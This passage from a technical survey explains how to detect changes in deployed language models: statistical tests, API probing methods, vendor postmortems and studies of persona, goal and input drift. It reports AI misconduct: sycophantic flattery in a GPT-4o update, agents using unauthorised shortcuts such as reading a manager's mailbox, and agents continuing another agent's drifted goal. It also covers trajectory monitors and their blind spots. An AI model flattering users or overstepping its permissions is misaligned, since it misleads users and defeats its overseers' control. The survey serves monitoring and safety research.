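
If each version attempts *n* separate tasks, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is the square root of (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33)/*n*. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the alarm to sound 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting 0.03 equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

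$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.67 \times 0.33)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}755$$

or about 3,800 tasks per version. Detecting a drop half as large would take about four times as many.

The number falls if both versions attempt the same tasks, because the developer can then ignore how hard each task is and look only at the tasks whose result changed. Write *d* for the share of tasks that one version passes and the other fails. The number of tasks becomes

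$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(d - 0.03^2)}{0.03^2}$$

If the new version fails 6% of tasks that the old one passed, and passes 3% that the old one failed, *d* is 9% and the developer needs about 780 tasks, or 1,560 runs in total, instead of about 7,500 runs without pairing. But if 36% of results change, as in the Gemini example, the developer needs about 3,100 tasks, or 6,200 runs, so pairing saves little. It saves nothing at 43%, the share we would expect if the two versions' results were unrelated. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces the random flips but requires more runs.

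These counts assume that the tasks are independent. Kaplan worded each question six ways but treated the six versions as one unit, because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree. Kaplan also found that an AI judge's inconsistency caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, so extra questions would improve precision more than a better judge would.

### Model equality testing

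Success rates record only whether each reply succeeded, and many tasks have no automatic score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the replies themselves. The user needs one sample of replies from the API and another from a reference, which can be the same API at an earlier date or, for an open-weight model, a copy that the user runs.

In their main experiments, the researchers used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and drew an average of ten replies per prompt from each source. They took pairs of replies to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same token. They averaged this count over pairs within the reference sample (*k*₁₁), pairs within the API sample (*k*₂₂) and pairs with one reply from each (*k*₁₂). The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

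$$\text{MMD} = k_{11} + k_{22} - 2k_{12}$$

If both samples come from the same distribution, mixed pairs match about as often as pairs within a sample, and the statistic is close to zero. If pairs within each sample match at 6 positions on average but mixed pairs match at only 4, the statistic is 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4.

To find out whether 4 is large, the user can run a permutation test, which requires no theory of how language models vary. The user pools all the replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the statistic. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a value of at least 4, the user concludes that the distributions differ.

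Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered. Some had weights stored at lower numerical precision (quantization), which makes a model cheaper to run. Others had a watermark, a bias in word choice that makes the text traceable. The test's median power was 77.4%. It also had more than 50% power to detect that a Llama model had been fine-tuned on computer code for 42 steps, even though the prompts were still from Wikipedia. An update for one purpose can therefore change a model's output on unrelated inputs, so a general probe set is worth running.

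Audits in summer 2024 tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. At 11 of them, the distribution of outputs differed from that of the weights Meta had released, in some cases by as much as Llama-3 8B differs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A different distribution is not necessarily worse. On coding problems, the size of the difference accounted for only 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

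### Tracking log probabilities

A one-dollar audit becomes expensive when it runs every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper signal. Some APIs return the chosen token along with the 5 to 20 most probable tokens and the logarithm of each one's probability. A single reply then contains several precise numbers instead of one random draw.

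The method sends the letter "x", requests one token of output, and repeats this several times on each of two occasions. The log probabilities fluctuate slightly even if the model has not changed, because its calculations depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. The researchers therefore average the log probability of each token *i* on each occasion, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, and compute the mean absolute difference over all *m* tokens that appeared:

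$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |a_i - b_i|$$

A permutation test then checks whether *S* is larger than chance would explain. One letter is enough because fine-tuning and quantization typically change all of a model's weights, which shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt. The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights, was harder to detect.

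They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. They could not confirm these changes. Two of the providers they asked did not reply, and two others declined to give details. At least one of the 37 looks superficial, since the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

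The method detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This fits the suspicion that many changes in OpenAI's backend codes don't affect the output, although the two studies cover different periods. The method misses changes that appear only after the first token, such as a setting that makes replies shorter. It also depends on the provider's cooperation. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each test more expensive there.

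### Prompts on which two answers are tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the text of the reply, so it can be used on endpoints that don't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned them. The test uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied for most probable.

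Suppose two tokens have scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ inside the model. At temperature *T*, and ignoring all other tokens, the probability of the first is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T}}$$

If the scores are equal, *p*₁ is 50% at any temperature. If an update then raises *z*₁ by 0.01, *p*₁ becomes 50.25% at a temperature of 1, and detecting the change would take a very large sample. At a temperature of 0.001, *p*₁ becomes 99.995%, and a few replies are enough. If the first token had already been ahead by 2, the same update would make no visible difference at low temperature. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change almost always grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and disappears if they are not.

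Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and server fluctuations make near-ties behave like them. To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample each of these prompts 50 times as a reference. To test for a change later, they send five of them three times each and measure how far the mix of answers has moved from this reference. Using five prompts protects against false alarms, because a prompt that is still evenly tied will give three identical answers a quarter of the time, but all five will do so only about 0.1% of the time.

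The table compares the methods, along with the older approach of scoring a model on 100 algebra questions. Sensitivity is the chance that a test scores an altered model above an unaltered one, averaged over many alterations, so guessing would give 0.5. Costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the API must return | Cost per year | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
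| Model equality testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | Text, at temperature zero | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The last figure comes from a larger set of models and alterations than the other three, so the small gap between the two cheapest methods means little.

The researchers found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, they had tested 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI publicly confirmed one of these in its changelog on January 29, 2026, writing that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would now go to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters.

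### Changed behaviour and lost capability

None of these tests shows what has changed or whether it matters, and a dispute from 2023 shows why that is a separate question. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks, including a fall from 52% to 10% in the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly. Chishti and colleagues describe this as a drop "without any version change", but Chauvin and colleagues note that the two versions were explicitly different. Silent changes were already common by then. In *How Did the Model Change?* (2022), the same three researchers had found significant shifts between 2020 and 2021 in 12 of 36 applications of commercial prediction APIs.

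The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model's behaviour on a particular prompt can change without any loss of capability, meaning what the model can do with a suitable prompt. They were responding to the many readers who took the 2023 results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The June version tended to put formatting marks around its code, so otherwise correct code failed when the test ran it unedited.

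A developer can distinguish a formatting change from a loss of capability by removing the formatting marks, or by asking for plain code, and running the tests again. If the success rate recovers, the model had kept its capability. But software that ran GPT-4's output directly would have broken in June even if the model could still write correct code.

Model diffing looks for differences between two versions of a model without specifying in advance what those differences might be. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave both versions the same 1,000 prompts from real users. Another language model described how each pair of replies differed, and software grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses, which the researchers checked on 500 new prompts. When they compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found that the newer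 one used more tables and mathematical notation. A direct count confirmed this. The share of replies containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

The same method failed on a model with a hidden assumption that its user was a woman. It correctly detected that the model's replies were shorter and less detailed, but it missed the assumption because the model almost never expressed it in response to those prompts. Access to a model's internal activity may help in such cases. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a network to separate the internal features that two models share from those that only one of them has. One feature they found only in Llama 3.1 8B was for American exceptionalism, and amplifying it made the model assert American superiority. Outside users of a closed model cannot do this because they cannot see its internal activity.

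### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. According to OpenAI, as summarised by Ristea and Mavroudis, a training update had given too much weight to short-term signs of user approval. OpenAI reversed the update within four days. The model's name did not change, so users could not tell which version they were talking to, and researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

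Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the problem before release, but they did not test this on GPT-4o. Scores based on what users like can be misleading here, because they could have risen while the model became less honest. A probe set for this problem would therefore need prompts in which the user is wrong and the right reply is to disagree.

### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

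Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the software that runs its Claude models. In one of them, Anthropic's servers began on August 5, 2025 to send some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to machines set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the problem much worse, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and completed it on its own platforms by September 16.

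On August 25, a faulty configuration on one type of server began causing models to give high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in replies, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

Anthropic introduced the last bug on August 25 or 26 (its account gives both dates) with new code for choosing the next token. In December 2024, its engineers had found that their software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and had added a workaround. The new code removed this workaround because the engineers believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.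 Whether the fault appeared depended on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports that matched the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. Anthropic didn't report what share of traffic this bug or the stray characters affected.

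Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. By the sample-size formula, the routing bug would have been hard to detect in August. Suppose Claude succeeded on 70% of tasks and failed every task that went to a wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall success rate would drop to 69.4%, and detecting that would take about 105,000 independent tasks per version. With 16% affected, fewer than 300 would be enough. These estimates apply only if test requests take the same route as users' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one, which suggests that it did not do so before. An outside probe that sent one request an hour would also have had trouble, because with 0.8% of requests affected, there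 is an 82% chance that a day's 24 requests would all be unaffected.

User reports exposed the problem slowly. The early ones, in August, looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic investigated only late in the month, when the reports had become frequent and persistent. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's change in request distribution. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Specific descriptions and examples from users eventually helped the company isolate the bugs.

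### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The problems in Claude Code the following spring came from the harness, and evaluations missed them for different reasons. Anthropic has not said what share of traffic the problems affected.

On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged this a good trade and announced the change in the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default until the company reversed its decision. Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind the loss, but its tests had measured the loss correctly, so this was not really a failure of detection.

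The March 26 bug, which repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, so a probe set of fresh conversations would never have triggered it. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Some users reported reaching their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because each deletion forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored. Its engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the bug, and fixed it on April 10. When they later gave two of their own models the faulty code to review, with the surrounding code as context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

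The April 16 instruction told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final replies, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's pre-release evaluations did not include the one on which scores fell. It found the drop later by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations on each version. It now runs a broad set for every change to the system prompt, and it plans to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public. Anthropic says it could find and fix the problems because users sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples.

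## Change in behaviour during a long conversation or task

A model's behaviour can change even if its weights and harness stay the same, because each reply depends on the whole context. After an hour of work, a coding agent's context may hold thousands of lines of code, error messages and its own earlier replies. If its developers validated it only on short tasks, they didn't test it with a context like this.

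We can measure the effect by comparing the probabilities of a model's answers to the same question with and without the accumulated context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models about moral dilemmas and safety, had them debate another model for ten rounds, then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. On political questions, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading long texts and 1.7% after doing its own web research. These figures count every change, including any that a good argument justified.

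A very long context can make a model worse at many things, whatever the text is about, so an empty context is not always the best control. A second control replaces the real conversation with neutral filler of the same length. If the answers change after the real conversation but not after the filler, the content caused the change. Each condition needs repeated samples, as when comparing two versions of a model.

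### The Assistant Axis

Developers train a chat model to play a character, usually a helpful and careful assistant. Persona drift is a gradual departure from the character a model is supposed to play. In 2024, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found it within eight rounds of LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself. They suspected that the cause was attention decay, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes as a fall in the system prompt's weight relative to the growing conversation.

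Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for persona drift in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers computes for every token. They worked with three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and answered the same 240 questions in each role. A judge model discarded replies that did not fit the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one vector *a*ᵣ per role, and did the same for the model's default character. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average role:

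$$v = a_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r$$

where *R* is the number of role vectors. As a check, they also computed the direction along which the roles differ most from one another. At each model's middle layer, its cosine similarity with the axis was above 0.71 (a value of 1 would mean the same direction).

To track a conversation, the researchers averaged the activations over each reply and projected the result onto the axis. A high value means the reply is close to the default assistant. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another language model playing the user. All three models stayed near the default in coding and writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature.

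The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, so this movement is less cumulative than the word "drift" suggests. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. However, the user's messages also depended on the conversation so far. In one test, a prompt cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and its replies fell far from the default. A series of ordinary requests for explanations brought them back, and Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

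A reply far from the default is not necessarily harmful. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful replies. Across all the roles, a reply's position correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude) with the rate of harmful replies on the next turn.

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the movement. Their method, activation capping, changes a layer's activations *h* whenever the projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ:

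$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and the formula changes nothing. The researchers set τ near the default assistant's typical value and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful replies to one set of attacks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four benchmarks of general ability.

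Those attacks told the model to play a harmful character from the start, so the 60% figure does not measure protection against gradual drift. The evidence for that protection is a handful of replayed conversations. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. With capping, it gave more cautious answers to the same messages, but because those messages were fixed, we cannot tell how the user would have responded to the new answers. None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning.

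The Assistant Axis measures distance from the model's default character, which may not be the one an operator wants. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes models that were instructed to be sarcastic or cold but became more like their usual selves over 100 turns. This is drift from the operator's instructions, but the axis might well register it as a return to normal. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and doesn't treat it as the only location of the assistant character.

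### Drift in real coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO*, a benchmark first released in May 2026, measures persona drift through a model's replies. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions that people had recorded with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied the context at chosen points, added a probe question to the copy, and discarded the copy after the reply so that no probe could affect later ones. They also put the same probe after filler that matched the session in length and turn structure.

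The main probes are five questions about the model as a programmer, such as its favourite programming language. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 3, where 3 means that it fully keeps the cautious manner of the default assistant. The drift gap averages the difference in score *J* over the set of probes *P*:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(J_p^{\text{filler}} - J_p^{\text{real}}\right)$$

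In one comparison, a model said it had no preference after the filler and scored 3, but chose Python after the real session and scored 0. Many users would not mind this change in manner. On factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models had a gap of zero.

The researchers tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 agent steps, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. To find out when the gap appears, they sampled four Anthropic models more densely near the start of the session. The gaps below have margins of error of up to about 0.5.

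| Agent steps so far | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.24 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by the first step, Haiku 4.5 by the fifth and Sonnet 4.6 by the twenty-fifth, while Opus 4.1 showed no drift. In a smaller pilot, Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.60 at the first step, which would have looked like drift from the start.

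Across all 57 sessions, the gap for Sonnet 5 was present at the earliest checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction, in which the harness replaces older context with a summary, made almost no difference over 169 occurrences. An unrelated coding session, or the same session in shuffled order, produced about the same gap as the original. So the shift seems to come from having real agent work in the context, and hardly at all from the particular history.

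The size of the effect is less certain. Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.165 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but as low as −0.116 with other judges, and the consensus of five judges was only 0.037. The judges agreed more on which models drift most. A September extension to newer models found gaps of 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. All 23 models in the original comparison read a transcript produced by Claude, so for models other than Claude the test shows how they react to another model's work.

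Some effects can be measured without a judge. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction, Sonnet 4.6's replies were typically seven to nine times as long after a real session as after filler. The difference disappeared with stricter requests, such as for a one-word answer.

A short reminder restored the judge's scores to nearly 3 on most models. But the reminder includes the statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is close to the answer that scores a 3. The recovery is therefore good evidence that the model still follows a recent instruction, but weaker evidence that it has regained its original character.

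Ding and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant Axis explains the drift. They pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end, but its score fell slightly, by 0.24. However, they intervened at only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had needed to cap several at once. *Social Priors* (2026) also reports that capping did not change how far models endorsed the claims they had learned from fine-tuning on different accounts of AI users. A monitor that tracks only the axis could therefore miss changes in behaviour, so it should run alongside probes of the replies.

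### Simulated figures for agent drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much more alarming figures from 847 simulated workflows. Task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%, and drift began after a median of 73 interactions. Rath used synthetic labels for which decisions were correct, and modelled the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 agents rather than measuring it in deployed systems.

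A simulation like this can show what values a proposed drift index would take if agents degraded as the model assumes, but not whether real agents degrade that way, or how often or how soon. Likewise, the 81.5% reduction in drift claimed for Rath's three remedies is a reduction in simulated drift.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Rath's index runs from 0 to 1. At the stated rates, it falls by 0.16 over the first 100 interactions and by 0.38 between interactions 300 and 400, for a total of at least 0.54. But Rath reports that the fastest-falling of the index's four components declined by only 46% over 500 interactions.

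Rath uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow as a baseline, which would be a poor choice for some of the models in ContextEcho. Sonnet 4.5's manner had already changed by the first step, so a baseline from the start of the session would include the drift it is meant to help detect.

### Goals inherited from a weaker agent

Goal drift is a departure from the objective an agent received, and it matters more than a change in manner because the agent acts on its objective. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions. No investment serves both aims. At each step *t*, the researchers compute

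$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{against}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where the *B*s are the amounts in stocks that fit the goal, in stocks that go against it, and in the total budget. With 70% of the budget in profitable stocks and 30% in low-emission ones, the score is 0.3. Idle money counts too, so 70% in profitable stocks and 30% in cash gives 0.15.

Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but seven newer models and variants showed little or no drift. Those newer models then continued for ten steps from the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. A model can therefore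 pass a long test that starts with an empty context and still fail when it takes over another agent's work.

In another test, the system prompt made emissions the agent's goal for 32 steps, then required it to return to profit. Newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch back, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten more steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell the old low-emission stocks. An agent's stated goal and latest action can therefore both look right while earlier decisions it has not reversed still make the result wrong.

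Menon and colleagues repeated the experiments in a simulated emergency room, where the models recovered much better after taking over. They suspect this is because sorting a queue of patients is simpler than managing a portfolio. They ran each investment experiment only ten times and each emergency-room experiment five times, and the results varied a lot between runs. The study shows that inherited drift can happen, but the rates it measured probably don't apply to other tasks or to current models.

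### Telling adaptation from drift

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing date test. The agent plans to edit the code that reads dates, then finds in a log that the server's time zone is wrong and corrects that setting instead. This is adaptation to new information rather than drift. Whether a detector wrongly flags it as drift depends on the reference it compares the agent's behaviour against.

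Fresh-context behaviour is a poor reference here. A fresh copy of the model given only the original request would probably start with the date code, so the comparison would show a change. Ding and colleagues found, in small samples, that context can be useful in this way. When the next step continued the same task, Sonnet 4.6 matched the recorded tool arguments better with the real context than with an unrelated session of equal length. The advantage nearly vanished when the task had changed. A detector that treated every difference from behaviour with unrelated context as a fault would penalise an agent for using relevant information from earlier in the session, such as which file it was editing.

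A fairer control gives the fresh copy the new evidence without the rest of the history. If the copy reads the log and also corrects the time zone, the evidence is enough to explain the agent's change of plan. If it still edits the date code, something else in the session may be responsible, and a person should review it. This control works badly when the relevant evidence is spread over the whole conversation. OpenAI, for example, wants ChatGPT to recognise signs of self-harm that become clear only over several messages. The control is also only as reliable as the fresh copy, which may misread the log.

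The stated goal is a better reference for the time-zone case, since both plans serve it. Comparing behaviour with the goal also reveals some failures that look like diligence. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task, for example when an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found what it needs. But the goal alone is not enough, because an action can serve it without being authorised. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to draft a follow-up email and searches a manager's mailbox for useful details without authorisation.

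Cao and colleagues judge an agent by whether it stays within its permissions, which cover the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may continue. They built 648 tasks, each with an unauthorised shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% of its runs but overstepped its permissions in 57.1%. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 2.9%, largely because it completed few tasks (26.9%). For 86% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcut was usually avoidable. The tasks were designed to tempt the agent, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

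Overstepping permissions is also not always drift from a validated baseline. If Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57% of such runs during validation and oversteps in the same share now, it has a serious fault, but its behaviour has not changed. We can use permissions to judge whether an action is acceptable, but we need the earlier record to judge whether it is new.

Instructions also have weaknesses as a reference, because they can be incomplete or change. GPT-5-mini scored worse in the investment task when the prompt did not state that the budget included stocks it already held, and it may simply have misunderstood. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions halfway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Comparing their decisions before and after the switch would have shown no drift, even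 though the models should have changed their behaviour.

Instructions can be wrong. The emergency-room agent had instructions to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the researchers scored any other ordering as drift. An agent that moved a dying uninsured patient to the front would raise its drift score, but most people would probably prefer it to the agent that obeyed. The score measures how closely the agent follows its prompt, so someone has to judge separately whether the agent should follow it.

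Checking one action at a time is not enough with any of these references. Suppose the agent corrects the time zone, notices that other servers have odd settings, and starts to tidy those as well. Each edit follows naturally from the one before, but the developer asked only for a working date test. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares everything an agent has done so far with its authorised role, its goal and the evidence available to it. The paper reports that this was much more informative than scoring single steps, but that detection was harder when an agent appeared to verify its work without real evidence, or carried on after finishing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company added monitoring of whole trajectories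 before restoring limited access.

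## Change in the inputs and recognition of unfamiliar cases

Even if the model, its harness and its context stay the same, the inputs can change. The whole population of inputs can shift, or a single input can be unfamiliar, and either can happen without the other. If a hospital starts to admit more elderly patients, its population has changed, even if its classifier was trained on thousands of similar patients. When a hospital for adults X-rays one injured child, the image is unfamiliar but will not noticeably alter the month's statistics. We can detect a changed population by comparing two samples of inputs, but detecting an unfamiliar input requires a score that the system can compute before anyone acts on its decision. Both methods can work without labels, so they don't show directly whether the decisions are right.

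### Comparing two samples of inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one number, such as body temperature, in an old and a new sample. For every value *t*, the analyst finds the share of each sample at or below *t*, written *F*(*t*), and takes the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D = \max_t |F_{\text{old}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)|$$

If 80% of last year's patients had a temperature of 38°C or less, but only 70% of this month's patients do, *D* is at least 0.10. With 1,000 patients in each sample, *D* must exceed about 0.061 to set off an alarm at the 5% level, and with 100 in each, it must exceed 0.19. The test is good at detecting when many values shift in the same direction, but poor at detecting changes in the extremes. If only the hottest 1% of patients become hotter, *D* cannot exceed 0.01, and detecting a difference of that size takes about 37,000 patients in each sample.

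Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features combine. Suppose half of a hospital's patients used to have both a fever and a fast pulse, and the other half had neither. Now half have only a fever and half have only a fast pulse. Each symptom is as common as before, so separate tests detect no change, even though the hospital previously had no patients with just one of the two symptoms.

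The population stability index, which banks use to monitor credit scores, sorts the values into bins. If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the old and new shares of cases in bin *i*, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The population stability index is zero if the share of cases in each bin has not changed, and by convention a value below 0.1 does not call for an alert. The index does not detect movement within a bin, and the fixed threshold is not adjusted for sample size. With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, the index averages about 0.18 by chance alone, so a small clinic using the 0.1 threshold would get frequent false alarms.

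Maximum mean discrepancy, which Gao and colleagues used on language models' replies, can compare many features at once. It is large when pairs from the same sample resemble each other more than pairs with one case from each sample do. For patients or images, analysts usually measure resemblance with a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two cases grows. This detects the change in fever and pulse, because the new patients resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones. The test loses power if the function falls so fast that no two cases resemble each other, or so slowly that all of them do.

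In a classifier two-sample test, the analyst labels each case as old or new, trains a classifier on half of the cases to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. With 400 test cases, 56% accuracy is 2.4 standard errors above chance, which is enough for an alarm. The test can detect any difference that the chosen classifier can learn. A classifier that only adds up weighted features would still miss the change in fever and pulse, while a decision tree could find it. A powerful classifier may instead pick up something trivial, such as a new file format. But the analyst can look at the cases the classifier was most confident about to see what is new about them.

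### A small change that raises the error rate

None of these statistics reflects where the system makes its mistakes. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 5% of outpatients, 5% of ward patients and 40% of intensive-care patients, and the mix of patients changes as follows.

| Patients | Share before | Share now | Error rate | Part of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | 50% | 40% | 5% | 0.022 |
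| Ward | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0 |
| Intensive care | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.041 |

The stability index is about 0.063, well below 0.1. But the overall error rate rises from 12% to 15.5%, because intensive-care patients now contribute 12 percentage points of error instead of 8.

Other changes produce a higher index without increasing the error rate. If the shares move to 60%, 30% and 10%, the index is 0.088 and the error rate falls to 8.5%. If outpatients and ward patients swap shares, the index is 0.20, twice the usual threshold, but the error rate stays at 12%.

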